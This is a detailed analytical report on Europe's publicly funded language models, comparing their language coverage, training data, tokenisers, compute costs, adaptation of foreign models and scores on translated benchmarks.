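ALIA's base model was trained on text in 35 European languages, but its instruction training concentrated on five: Spanish, Catalan, Basque, Galician and English. BSC does not guarantee performance in the others, according to the model card reproduced by the hosting company FriendliAI. This focus is sensible for Spain, but it makes ALIA a doubtful option for an office that works in Lithuanian.

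The government and the developers also describe the model's readiness differently. In *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025), the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service calls ALIA public infrastructure and reports demonstrations in legal work, citizen services and emergency management. BSC's model card describes the model as an experimental research product, offers no warranty and advises against using it in production without a proper risk assessment. A public body considering ALIA should give more weight to the model card, since BSC built the model.

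### Other national efforts

Italy's best-known public model is Minerva. Sapienza University of Rome built it within FAIR, a national research partnership that also draws on the EU recovery fund, and trained it on the Leonardo supercomputer. The largest version has 7 billion parameters and came out in November 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It covers Italian and English.

In France, the software company Linagora led the development of Lucie-7B, released in January 2025. The developers used the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer to train it, mainly on French and English text with smaller amounts of German, Spanish and Italian, and published the training data. France has less need of a public model than most countries because a French company, Mistral, already develops language models.

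The Dutch government put €13.5 million into GPT-NL in 2023. Its developers are the research institute TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which runs computing services for Dutch universities. They set out to train the model from scratch, only on text they had the right to use. Obtaining that text took time, and the main training run did not begin until 2025.

The Nordic countries started early. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, developed GPT-SW3 for Swedish, Norwegian, Danish, Icelandic and English, and had openly released versions with up to 40 billion parameters by the end of 2023. In Finland, Silo AI and the University of Turku trained Poro, a 34-billion-parameter model for Finnish and English, on LUMI. They released the finished model in 2024 under Apache 2.0.

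Poland has two projects, and both have built on foreign or commercial models. The digital ministry spent about 14.5 million złoty (roughly €3.5 million) on PLLuM, which a group of Polish universities and institutes released in February 2025 in sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Volunteers at the SpeakLeash foundation developed Bielik with the Cyfronet computing centre in Kraków.

Research institutes in Greece and Bulgaria have also adapted US models. The Athena Research Center in Athens adapted one of Meta's models to make Krikri, an 8-billion-parameter model for Greek. INSAIT, in Sofia, adapted Google's Gemma 2 for the versions of BgGPT that it released in November 2024, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. Adapting a model costs far less than training one from scratch, which helps explain why small teams could release models this large.

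### Mistral

Mistral has resources that no public programme can match. In September 2025 investors led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, put €1.7 billion into the company, about 45 times OpenEuroLLM's budget. Mistral earns money by selling access and services, so it publishes the weights of many models, keeps others closed and does not release its training data. Public teams compete with Mistral but also use its models. Polish, Greek and Bulgarian developers all built early models on Mistral 7B, which the company released in September 2023 under Apache 2.0. Mistral's newest open-weight model, Large 4, has about 14 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model.

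### The public models side by side

The table lists the main public releases, where "B" means billions of parameters. The dates are for the versions shown, and several teams have released updates since.

| Model | Developer | Size | Languages | Openness and licence | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM | EuroLLM consortium | 1.7B, 9B, 22B | 35, including the EU-24 | Fully open (22B), Apache 2.0 | Sept 2024, Dec 2024, Dec 2025 |
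| Prelude (base only) | OpenEuroLLM | 9B | 35 | Fully open except for some data still to come, Apache 2.0 | Dec 2026 |
| Teuken | OpenGPT-X | 7B | EU-24 | Open-weight, Apache 2.0 or research only | Nov 2024 |
| TildeOpen (base only) | Tilde | 30B | 34, including 23 of the EU-24 | Open-weight, CC-BY-4.0 | Sept 2025 |
| Apertus 1.0 | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | 8B, 70B | 1,811 in training text | Fully open, Apache 2.0 | Sept 2025 |
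| Apertus 1.5 | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | 8B, 70B | Builds on 1.0 | Fully open, Apache 2.0 plus use policy | July 2026 |
| Salamandra | BSC | 2B, 7B | 35 | Open weights and code, Apache 2.0 | Oct 2024 |
| ALIA | BSC | 40B | 35; instruction training mainly in 5 | Open weights and code, Apache 2.0 | Jan 2025; instruction-tuned Dec 2025 |
| Minerva | Sapienza University | up to 7B | Italian, English | Fully open, Apache 2.0 | Nov 2024 |
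| Lucie | Linagora and partners | 7B | 5 | Fully open, Apache 2.0 | Jan 2025 |
| GPT-SW3 | AI Sweden | up to 40B | 5 | Open-weight, own licence | by end of 2023 |
| Poro | Silo AI, University of Turku | 34B | Finnish, English | Open-weight, Apache 2.0 | 2024 |
| PLLuM | Polish consortium | 8B to 70B | Mainly Polish | Open-weight, licence varies | Feb 2025 |
| BgGPT | INSAIT | up to 27B | Bulgarian, English | Open-weight, Gemma terms | Nov 2024 |
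| Krikri | Athena Research Center | 8B | Greek, English | Open-weight, Llama licence | Feb 2025 |

A model's language count can refer to different stages of training. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apertus 1.0 learned to predict text in 1,811 languages but had instruction training in only 149, and some of those 149 may have had few examples. The instruction-training count is more useful to someone who wants a chatbot in Estonian, though only a test in Estonian can show how well the chatbot works.

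Few of these models are direct substitutes for one another. EuroLLM, Teuken, Salamandra and ALIA were all trained on text in the 24 official EU languages, and all have instruction-tuned versions. But Teuken and Salamandra are much smaller than EuroLLM-22B, and ALIA's instruction training focused on Spanish and English. An organisation that needs Icelandic could start with TildeOpen, but would first have to train it to follow instructions.

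### Projects that stalled or changed course

BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, is Europe's biggest public model and one of its oldest. More than a thousand researchers from around the world trained it in 2022 on the Jean Zay supercomputer, as part of a collaboration called BigScience. It is over four times the size of ALIA-40B, although BSC's director, Mateo Valero, later called ALIA-40B "the first sovereign and public model of this magnitude developed in Europe". BLOOM was a poor fit for the EU's language needs because its 46 languages included only four of the EU's official ones (English, French, Spanish and Portuguese). BigScience was a temporary collaboration and did not train a successor.

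In January 2025 Linagora opened a public chatbot based on Lucie and closed it within days, after users shared its wrong answers, including one that called cows' eggs a healthy food. The company admitted that it had opened the service too early, but kept the model's weights and data online. Lucie had received little instruction training, so the episode is better evidence of a premature release than of a bad base model.

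Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, was once Germany's main hope for a rival to OpenAI. In 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that a European language model was not enough of a business model by itself, and the company shifted its focus to software that helps firms and public offices use AI, including other developers' models. The German government is still funding the development of large models. In late 2025 the economy ministry put €20 million into SOOFI, a project to develop an open model with about 100 billion parameters.

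The Finnish team trained the first Poro model from scratch but built Poro 2, released in 2025, on Meta's Llama 3.1. By then AMD owned Silo AI, one of Poro's developers. Building on Llama may well give Finnish speakers a better model, but the project no longer shows that Finland can build one without a foreign supplier. OpenEuroLLM plans further versions of Poro.

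## Training data, tokenisers and computing power

Training a language model from scratch takes trillions of tokens, and most European languages have far less text than that online. Hakimov and colleagues found roughly 35 trillion words of English in two large public collections of web text, but fewer than 30 billion each of Latvian, Estonian and Slovenian, and fewer than 2 billion each of Irish and Maltese. At three tokens per word, 2 billion words of Maltese would be 6 billion tokens, or 0.15% of the 4 trillion used to train EuroLLM-22B.

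The shortage shows in the dialogue games, where open-weight models did much better in languages with more web text (a rank correlation of 0.72). The two closed American models again did not follow this pattern, so OpenAI and Anthropic have evidently found a way around the shortage but have not published it.

### Why the training text is mostly English

*EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) gives the mix of training text for the smaller EuroLLM model, which the developers later adapted for the 22B. In the first phase of training, English made up 50% of the tokens, the other 34 languages 45%, and code and mathematics 5%. The developers used so much English because most good text is in English. They cut its share to 32.5% for the second and third phases, and raised the share of code and mathematics to 7% in the second and 23% in the third.

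Average scores across 11 EU languages rose especially fast on three tests in the second phase. In the third phase, scores on two of the tests rose even faster, but the score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending to a short passage, fell slightly. The developers attribute the fall to the extra code and mathematics in the training data.

EuroLLM-22B was also trained in three phases: 3.6 trillion tokens, then 400 billion, then a short final phase. A program called EuroFilter scored web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. According to *EuroLLM-22B*, the developers sorted the pages into three tiers, one for each phase, and used the best tier last. The idea is that a model can learn a language from ordinary web pages and then refine that knowledge on better ones. The final phase also included 60 billion tokens of books and code, to prepare the model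 to handle 32,768 tokens at once instead of 4,096.

Prelude's developers used about 10 trillion tokens. English, mathematics and code made up 80%, which left about 2 trillion tokens for other languages. EuroLLM-9B's training data included about 1.9 trillion tokens in languages other than English, going by its percentages. Prelude therefore had two and a half times as much training text overall, but hardly any more in these languages. By contrast, *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) reports that about 60% of Teuken's training data was not in English.

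Apertus 1.0 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the most of these models. About 40% of them, or roughly 6 trillion, were not in English. These covered more than 1,800 languages in roughly the proportions found on the web, so most were in large languages, including many from outside Europe.

The Apertus developers also removed text from websites that had opted out of AI training. For the largest sites in their data, they checked the robots.txt files from January 2025, which list what crawlers may collect, and deleted blocked pages from web crawls going back to 2013. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that this removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. Losses that small probably explain little of the gap between Apertus and Qwen, although sites that opt out may have better text than average.

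English text can also help a model in other languages. OLMo-3.1-32B, despite its focus on English, slightly outscored EuroLLM-22B on the general-knowledge test in EU languages. But on WMT25, a translation test, it scored 57.2 against EuroLLM's 80.9. The comparison is imperfect because OLMo is the larger model, but it suggests that knowledge carries over between languages more easily than the ability to write them.

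### Filling the gaps with machine translation

Researchers from several European projects have tried to make up for missing text by translating English web pages. In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 155 million documents, about 100 billion tokens, into 36 languages. This produced about 4.8 trillion tokens, some of which went into Prelude. The documents came from the best-rated part of Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection. In earlier tests, OpenEuroLLM (2025) had found that this part consistently produced better models than other open datasets. The translated collection has 182 times as much Maltese as HPLT 3.0, a large collection of ordinary web text, and 153 times as much Irish.

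To test the translations, the researchers trained small models of identical design on 100 billion tokens each, some on translated text and some on ordinary web text. They compared the models in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. The models trained on translations needed only 28 billion tokens to match the final score of those trained on ordinary text, and their own final score was about 15% higher.

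The English originals had gone through stricter quality filtering than the ordinary web text, and the researchers acknowledge that this alone, rather than the translation, could explain the gain. Many of the tests were also translated from English, which favours a model trained on translated English. On tests written by Norwegians, models trained on native Norwegian text were better at completing idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster.

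The evidence on fluency is mixed. A DeepSeek model that judged short passages rated the models trained on translations at least as fluent as the others. In five of six languages, human readers more often preferred the models trained on native text, but they made only 482 judgements, about half of them in Swedish.

Maltese and Irish gain the most text, but the researchers did not test whether the added text improves models in either language. The translations came from small programs that translate one sentence at a time, because the stronger translation models did not cover Maltese or Irish. Idahl and colleagues recommend using translated text only to supplement native text.

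### How tokenisers affect cost

A tokeniser is a program that splits text into tokens. To build one, developers usually start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample of text. They stop when the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, reaches a chosen size. Common English words end up as single tokens, while many Maltese words remain split into several.

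Hakimov and colleagues measured fertility, the number of tokens per word, on Wikipedia articles in each language. English took about 1.4 tokens per word with almost every model. Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, Dutch and German took up to 1.9, while Finnish, Maltese, Latvian, Lithuanian, Estonian, Hungarian and Greek took 2.6 to 3.1.

A 1,000-word letter therefore takes about 1,400 tokens in English and 3,000 in Maltese. In July 2026 Mistral Large 3 cost $0.50 per million input tokens, so processing a million such letters would have cost about $700 in English and $1,500 in Maltese. Apertus 1.5, which uses the same number of tokens per word, can process 262,144 tokens at once, or about 187,000 words in English but only 87,000 in Maltese.

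Fertility, the number of tokens per word, overstates the difference for languages that fit more meaning into each word. The Finnish word *talossani* means "in my house", so a Finnish text needs fewer words than its English translation. In the dialogue games, where the tasks were equivalent, the median language other than English cost 31% more to run than English, rather than twice as much.

European tokenisers have not removed the disadvantage. The Apertus developers compared four tokenisers across 55 languages and adapted Mistral's, partly because the number of tokens it needed for the same text varied least between languages. But Nvidia also uses Mistral's tokeniser for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so Apertus has no advantage over that model in tokenisation.

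The EuroLLM team built its own tokeniser, with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Martins and colleagues found that it needed fewer tokens than Llama 3's for most languages other than English, and about as many as Gemma 2's. Gemma 2's vocabulary is twice as large, and every extra token in a vocabulary adds parameters to the model. Prelude's vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens. The tables that turn those tokens into numbers and back take up 2.1 billion of the model's 9.1 billion parameters, according to OpenEuroLLM's model card.

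### How much computing the models needed

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a mixture of experts, only the active parameters count. EuroLLM-22B has 22.6 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so its training took an estimated 6 × 22.6 billion × 4 trillion operations, or about 5.4 × 10²³.

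The table applies the rule to several models. The Qwen estimates use the 36 trillion training tokens that Alibaba reports for Qwen3. The EuroLLM developers obtained the scores by running the instruction-tuned models on MMMLU, the general-knowledge test in EU languages.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | MMMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | 9.2 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 61.5 |
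| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | 4 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |
| Prelude 9B | 9.1 billion | 10 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | not tested |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 54.0 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10²³ | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8 billion | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 79.9 |

EuroLLM-22B and Prelude took about the same amount of computing power to train, but Prelude is a smaller model trained on more text. Its smaller size makes it cheaper to run.

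Qwen3-32B took about 13 times as much computing as EuroLLM-22B, but this may not fully explain its higher score, because Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 15 points higher than EuroLLM-22B with only about 1.3 times as much. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on nine times as much text as EuroLLM-22B had, and also on the outputs of larger Qwen models. The 1.3 estimate leaves out the computing used for those larger models. A European team with EuroLLM's computing power could probably have produced a much better model, though it might have needed a stronger model's outputs to train on.

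Apertus 70B took nearly 12 times as much computing as EuroLLM-22B but scored lower. The likely reason is weaker instruction training rather than wasted computing, because its base model outperforms EuroLLM's. The Apertus team has since trained the 70B model on another 2 trillion tokens for version 1.5 (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). By the same rule, that update took more computing than EuroLLM-22B's pretraining, though some of the tokens represent images and sound.

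Preparing the text can also take a lot of computing power. Idahl and colleagues used about 3.1 million GPU hours for the larger translation models alone. By comparison, training Prelude took about 1.2 million hours on the same type of chip, assuming the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed.

### What better instruction training did for EuroLLM

The EuroLLM developers compared their old and new instruction training on similar base models. With the new training, the 9B model's MMMLU score in EU languages rose from 55.0 to 61.5, and the 22B model's from 61.2 to 65.6. The new 9B model matched the old 22B model, which has about two and a half times as many parameters.

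The 9B model's score on IFEval, an English test of following explicit instructions, also rose from 46.3 to 62.4. Translation scores barely changed. The developers call the improvements consistent, but HellaSwag scores in EU languages fell from 55.5 to 49.9 for the 9B model and from 66.4 to 62.6 for the 22B.

The new training set has about 10.6 million examples, up from 1.95 million for the original 9B model, and stronger models generated many of the answers. Only 20% of the set is in languages other than English, so the gains in EU languages came from mostly English examples. The developers had also extended the 9B base model to handle longer texts, which may explain a little of its improvement.

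Raising scores this way probably took little computing power. If the examples average 1,000 tokens, the developers' five passes through them total 53 billion tokens, little more than 1% of the pretraining text.

### What the developers borrowed

EuroLLM's developers took questions from public datasets and generated new answers with several stronger open models, mostly American and Chinese, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models. They used a scoring model built on Google's Gemma 2 to choose the best answers. They had also used foreign models to produce data for the final phase of pretraining. Qwen models rewrote mathematics problems and solved them, another Qwen model graded the solutions, and the developers kept only solutions that scored at least 9 out of 10. Gemma and Llama models supplied further examples.

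The Apertus team used a Qwen model to rate code samples, then trained its own classifier on the ratings. In the last stage of pretraining, it also included some older instruction data from EuroLLM, another European project. Llama 3 had written part of that data, so Apertus learned indirectly from an American model. The Tower+ models that did much of the translation for MultiSynt build on Gemma and Qwen.

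Prelude's architecture, the way its parts fit together, closely follows that of Alibaba's Qwen 3. This does little harm to Europe's independence, because Alibaba has published the design and cannot take it back, and OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude's parameters and tokeniser itself.

Relying on foreign models for training data is a bigger problem. European teams can keep the text that Qwen has already generated, just as they can keep downloaded weights, but they would lose an easy way to improve their models if foreign developers stopped releasing better ones. The EuroLLM team used an earlier version of its own model to generate some of the older instruction data, so it could do without foreign models, though quality would probably suffer.

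Training data generated by another model can also make a fully open model harder to inspect. Anyone can read the mathematics examples that Qwen generated for EuroLLM, but not the data used to train Qwen. If Qwen had memorised benchmark questions, it could have added reworded versions to EuroLLM's training data, and a search for exact copies would miss them.

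## Training from scratch or adapting a foreign model

Instead of training a model from scratch, a team that wants a good Bulgarian or Greek model can take an open-weight model from Google, Meta or Mistral and train it further on Bulgarian or Greek text. Researchers call this continued pretraining. It is the strongest alternative to projects such as EuroLLM, because several small teams have used it to get a better model for their language at a fraction of the cost.

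### How adaptation works

The first step in adapting a model is choosing which one to start from. The Finnish team behind Poro 2 tried several and found that a model's English ability best predicted how good its Finnish would become. *Continued Pretraining* (Zosa, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B adapted better to Finnish than multilingual models with weaker English did. This is awkward for European projects, since a model trained for many languages may not be the best starting point even for one of them. Size matters too. When the team left mathematics out of the training text, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost much less of its mathematical skill than the 8-billion one.

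The second step is to decide what to do about the tokeniser. Llama 3.1's uses an average of 2.73 tokens per Greek word. Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues (2025), in *Krikri*, added 20,992 tokens, mostly Greek, which cut the average to 1.65 and left English unchanged at 1.33. A model represents each token as a list of numbers. The team initially set each new token's list to the average of the lists for the pieces the old tokeniser would have split it into. They then trained only the new lists, on 5 billion tokens, before training the whole model.

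Other teams either replace the original model's tokeniser or keep it. Samuel, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024), in *Small Languages, Big Models*, gave Mistral's Nemo model a new, smaller vocabulary for Norwegian and Northern Sámi, which cut the number of tokens in texts by about 30%. The Polish developers of Bielik 11B v3 kept Mistral 7B's tokeniser because they wanted the model to handle more than 30 languages. *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026) reports that this tokeniser splits the preamble to Poland's constitution into 747 tokens, compared with 437 for EuroLLM's. The developers later made a version with a Polish tokeniser, which needs less computation to run in Polish. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026) reports a small loss in performance, with the average on a set of Polish tests falling from 65.9 to 64.1.

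The third step is to choose the mix of training text. A model adapted using only Finnish text gets worse at English, mathematics and code, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to include some text like the original training data, but developers have to guess what that data was. Poro 2's developers began with 70% Finnish text. Finnish scores rose by about 6 points and English scores fell by about 10, with the largest drop in mathematics. The developers settled on 30% Finnish, 30% English, 30% code and 10% mathematics.

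INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute behind BgGPT, also merges models. In *BgGPT 1.0*, Alexandrov, Raychev and colleagues (2024) trained one copy of Google's Gemma 2 27B on mainly Bulgarian text and another on text with more English, then combined their parameters. The original model's average English score was 74.5, and the two copies scored 74.2 and 73.4. The merged model scored 74.8 and kept the Bulgarian gains. The team repeated the procedure with new text.

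The last step is instruction tuning, for which small languages have too few examples. Poro 2's developers translated English requests into Finnish with the original Poro, which they had trained from scratch, and generated the answers with Llama 3.3 70B. The Bulgarian team merged Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 into its model because Google has not published its training data.

### What adaptation cost and gained

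The table gives each model's average score in its own language before and after adaptation. The BgGPT rows compare instruction-tuned models and the others compare base models. Each team chose its own tests, many of them translated from English, so scores cannot be compared across rows. The compute estimates assume six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Starting model | Tokens added | Estimated operations | Before | After |
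|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BgGPT 9B (Bulgarian) | Gemma 2 9B | about 100 billion | 5.5 × 10²¹ | 55.4 | 61.3 |
| BgGPT 27B (Bulgarian) | Gemma 2 27B | about 100 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| Krikri 8B (Greek) | Llama 3.1 8B | 110 billion | 5.3 × 10²¹ | 48.7 | 59.5 |
| Poro 2 8B (Finnish) | Llama 3.1 8B | 165 billion | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 39.2 | 50.0 |
| Poro 2 70B (Finnish) | Llama 3.1 70B | 165 billion | 6.9 × 10²² | 60.3 | 64.2 |
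| Bielik 11B v3 (Polish) | Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1.1 trillion | 7.4 × 10²² | 38.8 | 55.2 |

Krikri took about 2% as much computing as EuroLLM-9B. Its main training run used 16 Nvidia chips for about 50 days, or about 19,000 GPU hours. At €2 an hour, that would cost less than €40,000, excluding staff and failed experiments. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) describes adapting Llama 3.1 8B on an even smaller budget, with four chips.

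Bielik gained the most, but not only from Polish text, because its developers also enlarged it from 32 to 50 layers by stacking copies of existing ones. The base model scores below the previous version's 58.1 despite having five times as much training text, perhaps because that text now covers 32 languages. The instruction-tuned version scores 65.9, almost the same as an earlier one's 65.7. On a test of Polish language and culture, scores rose from 65.5 to 71.8.

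The adapted models mostly kept their English ability, and BgGPT and Krikri both finished slightly above their starting models in English. But Poro 2 8B fell from 78.0 to 54.8 on English school mathematics. The 70B model solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt, down from 57.3%, so a Finnish software company might do better with the original Llama.

The gains also shrink as the starting models improve. In Finnish, the weaker Llama gained 11 points and the stronger one 4. BgGPT 3.0, released in March 2026, builds on Gemma 3. INSAIT's *Announcing BgGPT 3.0* reports that the adapted models were only slightly better than Gemma 3 until the team merged them. After merging, the 27-billion-parameter version outscored Gemma 3 and two Qwen3 models, one with 235 billion parameters, on a group of Bulgarian tests that require written answers. The team had once aimed to train on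 100 billion tokens, but gains levelled off as it approached that amount, so it used less than 40 billion tokens of filtered web text, repeating the best documents.

Adaptation still reliably adds local knowledge. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) adapted Mistral's Ministral 3 8B using Swedish newspaper articles. Its score on questions about Sweden rose from 20.6 to 42.2, while its average on seven general Swedish tests slipped from 58.7 to 57.4. A version with all its parameters retrained averaged 45.9 on the general tests. Norwegian results are similar. After 250 billion tokens of further training, the adapted Nemo improved from 47.4 to 63.7 on the public broadcaster's quizzes but dropped from 62.8 to 56.7 on Belebele, a multilingual reading test.

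### Comparisons with models trained from scratch

In the best-matched experiment, Samuel and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters, using the same architecture, tokeniser and Norwegian text. One started from random weights and the other from an existing Mistral model. The adapted model scored higher on all four tests, by 64.8 to 43.7 in reading comprehension, 57.9 to 48.2 on quizzes, 57.2 to 53.4 in translation and 84.9 to 80.3 in recognising opinions. It also benefited from the computing Mistral had already used for training. That makes adaptation appealing to a Norwegian university, but it also means the experiment doesn't show which route uses less computing overall.

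*Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports an even wider gap between two models with 1.1 billion parameters. The model trained from scratch on 120 billion Portuguese tokens scored 11.7, while the one adapted from a mainly English model scored 27.1 with half as much Portuguese.

Adapting a foreign model helps less as the amount of training text grows. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) compares the two routes for Icelandic encoders, small models that analyse text instead of writing it. Starting from an English model roughly halved the Icelandic text needed, but the advantage over training from scratch narrowed with more training. One model adapted from a multilingual model, with its original tokeniser, scored 2.3 points lower in question answering than a model trained from scratch and used 2.8 times as much computing for the same text.

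In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much training it takes for a model built from scratch to outperform an adapted one. With 2-billion-parameter models in eight languages, it took 144 to 283 billion tokens, and larger models needed more. They measured how well the models predicted text, not how they scored on tests. Their starting model had been trained on far less text than Llama or Gemma, so outperforming an adapted version of either would probably take more tokens.

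Few European languages have that much text. The Finnish part of FineWeb2, the web collection used for Poro 2, has about 50 billion tokens. Developers can train on the same text more than once, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. The Norwegian model kept improving after four passes through the same text, while the Finnish team saw no reliable gain from a second pass.

All this is strong evidence against training a model from scratch on Norwegian or Bulgarian alone. It is weaker evidence against training models like EuroLLM and Apertus from scratch, because their developers used many languages, including a great deal of English. Such a model can already apply what it learned from English when it writes Bulgarian, which is much of the benefit of adapting a foreign model.

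These multilingual models can be compared only as finished products, which differ in size, data and age. On the Polish tests, Bielik's instruction-tuned model (65.9) beat the preview of EuroLLM-22B (55.2), which has twice as many parameters, and EuroLLM-9B (50.1). Among base models, though, Bielik led EuroLLM-9B by only 5 points, so better instruction training probably explains much of the gap between the instruction-tuned models. EuroLLM-9B's base model also did far better in Polish than the Mistral model that Bielik started from. The order is the same in Greek. On a translated instruction-following test, Krikri scored 67.5, EuroLLM-9B 51.3 and the original Llama 45.8. EuroLLM's developers have since improved their instruction training, so these gaps may now be smaller.

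Newer foreign models are harder to beat, even without adaptation. In Bulgarian, Martins and colleagues found that the unadapted Gemma 2 9B outscored EuroLLM-9B on three of four tests, including a translated MMLU (64.3 to 53.9). On the general Swedish tests, the unadapted Ministral 3 8B averaged 58.7, against 48.7 for Apertus 8B and 21.7 for GPT-SW3, a much older model trained from scratch on Nordic text. In Polish, Alibaba's unadapted Qwen3-14B scored 62.2, less than 4 points behind Bielik.

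### What comes with the starting model

Developers who adapt a foreign model cannot see the data it was originally trained on. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that Mistral may have trained Nemo on test questions, which could explain its high score on Belebele. If so, some of the apparent loss after adaptation came from forgetting memorized answers rather than from weaker reading comprehension. A public body that needs to show what its model was trained on cannot do so with BgGPT or Krikri, even if their developers carefully documented the text they added.

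Adapted models also inherit licence terms. The first Poro came with the Apache 2.0 licence, but Poro 2 is built on Llama and has Meta's licence. AMD Silo AI and TurkuNLP still call it "fully open source" in the model card, *Llama Poro 2 Long Base*, although Meta has not published Llama's training data. INSAIT describes BgGPT 3.0's licence as permissive, but the model builds on Gemma 3, whose terms let Google restrict its use. Teams can avoid such restrictions by choosing a starting model with a standard licence, as the Norwegian team did with Nemo.

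The larger uncertainty is whether the foreign developer will release its next model. BgGPT has moved from Mistral 7B to Gemma 2 and then Gemma 3, and much of its progress came from Google. When INSAIT compared the original Gemma 3 12B with its own older 27B model, Gemma was 9% better at following instructions, with less than half as many parameters. If Google stopped releasing weights, the Bulgarian team could keep adding Bulgarian knowledge but would lose these upgrades. Such a team might still be able to carry on for some time, since Bielik's developers were getting competitive Polish scores in January 2026 from a model that Mistral first released in 2023.

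### Whether an adapted model is sovereign

INSAIT treats adapting a foreign model as compatible with AI sovereignty. BNR's *INSAIT has presented BgGPT 3.0* (2026) calls the model strategically important for Bulgaria's sovereignty in AI. In its announcement, INSAIT says its projects for the National Revenue Agency and the National Audit Office run on dedicated infrastructure, "eliminating dependence on foreign providers". It adds that the revenue agency's system uses only open-weight models. INSAIT also presents MamayLM, its Ukrainian adaptation of Gemma 3, as a quick route to "Ukrainian AI autonomy".

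Martin Vechev, INSAIT's founder, told BNT in *Today INSAIT presented the new functionalities of the Bulgarian artificial intelligence* that BgGPT builds on open models such as Gemma, and that the institute's research made it better at Bulgarian facts and culture. The claim is that control over the finished model matters most. This is largely right for the revenue agency and for any other office that runs downloaded weights on its own machines.

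The argument against adapting a foreign model is that it doesn't provide full sovereignty, since Bulgaria can neither inspect Gemma's training data nor build the next Gemma. INSAIT thanks Google for the cloud credits it needed to train its models, so Google supplied the computing as well as the base model. Adaptation also gives engineers little practice in training a large model from scratch.

A country can avoid some of these objections by adapting a European model. Bielik is already built on a model from the French company Mistral, though Mistral's training data are secret too. Apertus and EuroLLM-22B are open to inspection, and AI Singapore has shown with Apertus that outsiders can build on such a model. The Finnish experiments suggest a drawback, since these models are weaker in English than the best foreign ones. Still, a few well-funded teams could train open base models, and national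 teams could add Bulgarian, Greek or Finnish for tens of thousands of euros in computing time. This would suit the public money available better than training a separate model from scratch for every country.

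## Knowledge and reasoning tests translated into the EU languages

Most scores European developers publish come from translated versions of well-known English benchmarks. On these tests, the publicly funded models beat small English-focused ones but trail the stronger American and Chinese open-weight models, often by 10 to 20 points. The gap is about as wide in the EU's other languages as in English, so weak language skills don't seem to be the cause.

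### What the tests cover

MMMLU is a translation of MMLU, and MMLU-ProX is a translation of the harder MMLU-Pro. MGSM contains translated mathematics problems from GSM8K. There are also translations of HellaSwag, in which models choose a sensible ending, and ARC-Challenge, which has multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

*EuroLLM-22B* gives averages restricted to the 24 official EU languages, but they cover fewer than 24 because the tests do not exist in all of them. The translated versions of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU include 11 languages, according to the EuroLLM-9B model card reproduced by FriendliAI. Of the ten languages in MGSM, only French, German and Spanish are official in the EU. A high average is therefore a good sign of a model's ability in German, but little evidence of its ability in Maltese.

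The EU20 suite covers more of Europe. In *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024) used translations of ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. OpenGPT-X, the German consortium that developed Teuken, published such results on its *European LLM Leaderboard*, which covers 21 languages but not Irish, Maltese or Croatian. In *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct*, Teuken's developers called the model competitive on European versions of four of the five tests.

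When the leaderboard opened in July 2024, it compared models with around 7 billion parameters (TU Dresden, 2024). It is based on the first version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face had replaced with harder tests a few weeks earlier. EU20 is still a reasonable way to check whether a small model is much worse in Estonian than in French, but it is not hard enough to separate the best models of 2026.

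### EuroLLM-22B and its rivals of 2025

The EuroLLM developers published the most detailed comparison in EU languages. They tested 14 instruction-tuned models with reasoning mode off and had three other models judge the answers. They ran each model with its developers' recommended settings and allowed answers up to its maximum length. The table shows ten of the models.

| Model | Openness | ARC | MMMLU | MMLU-ProX | MGSM | HellaSwag |
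|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B | Fully open | 80.7 | 61.5 | 39.0 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
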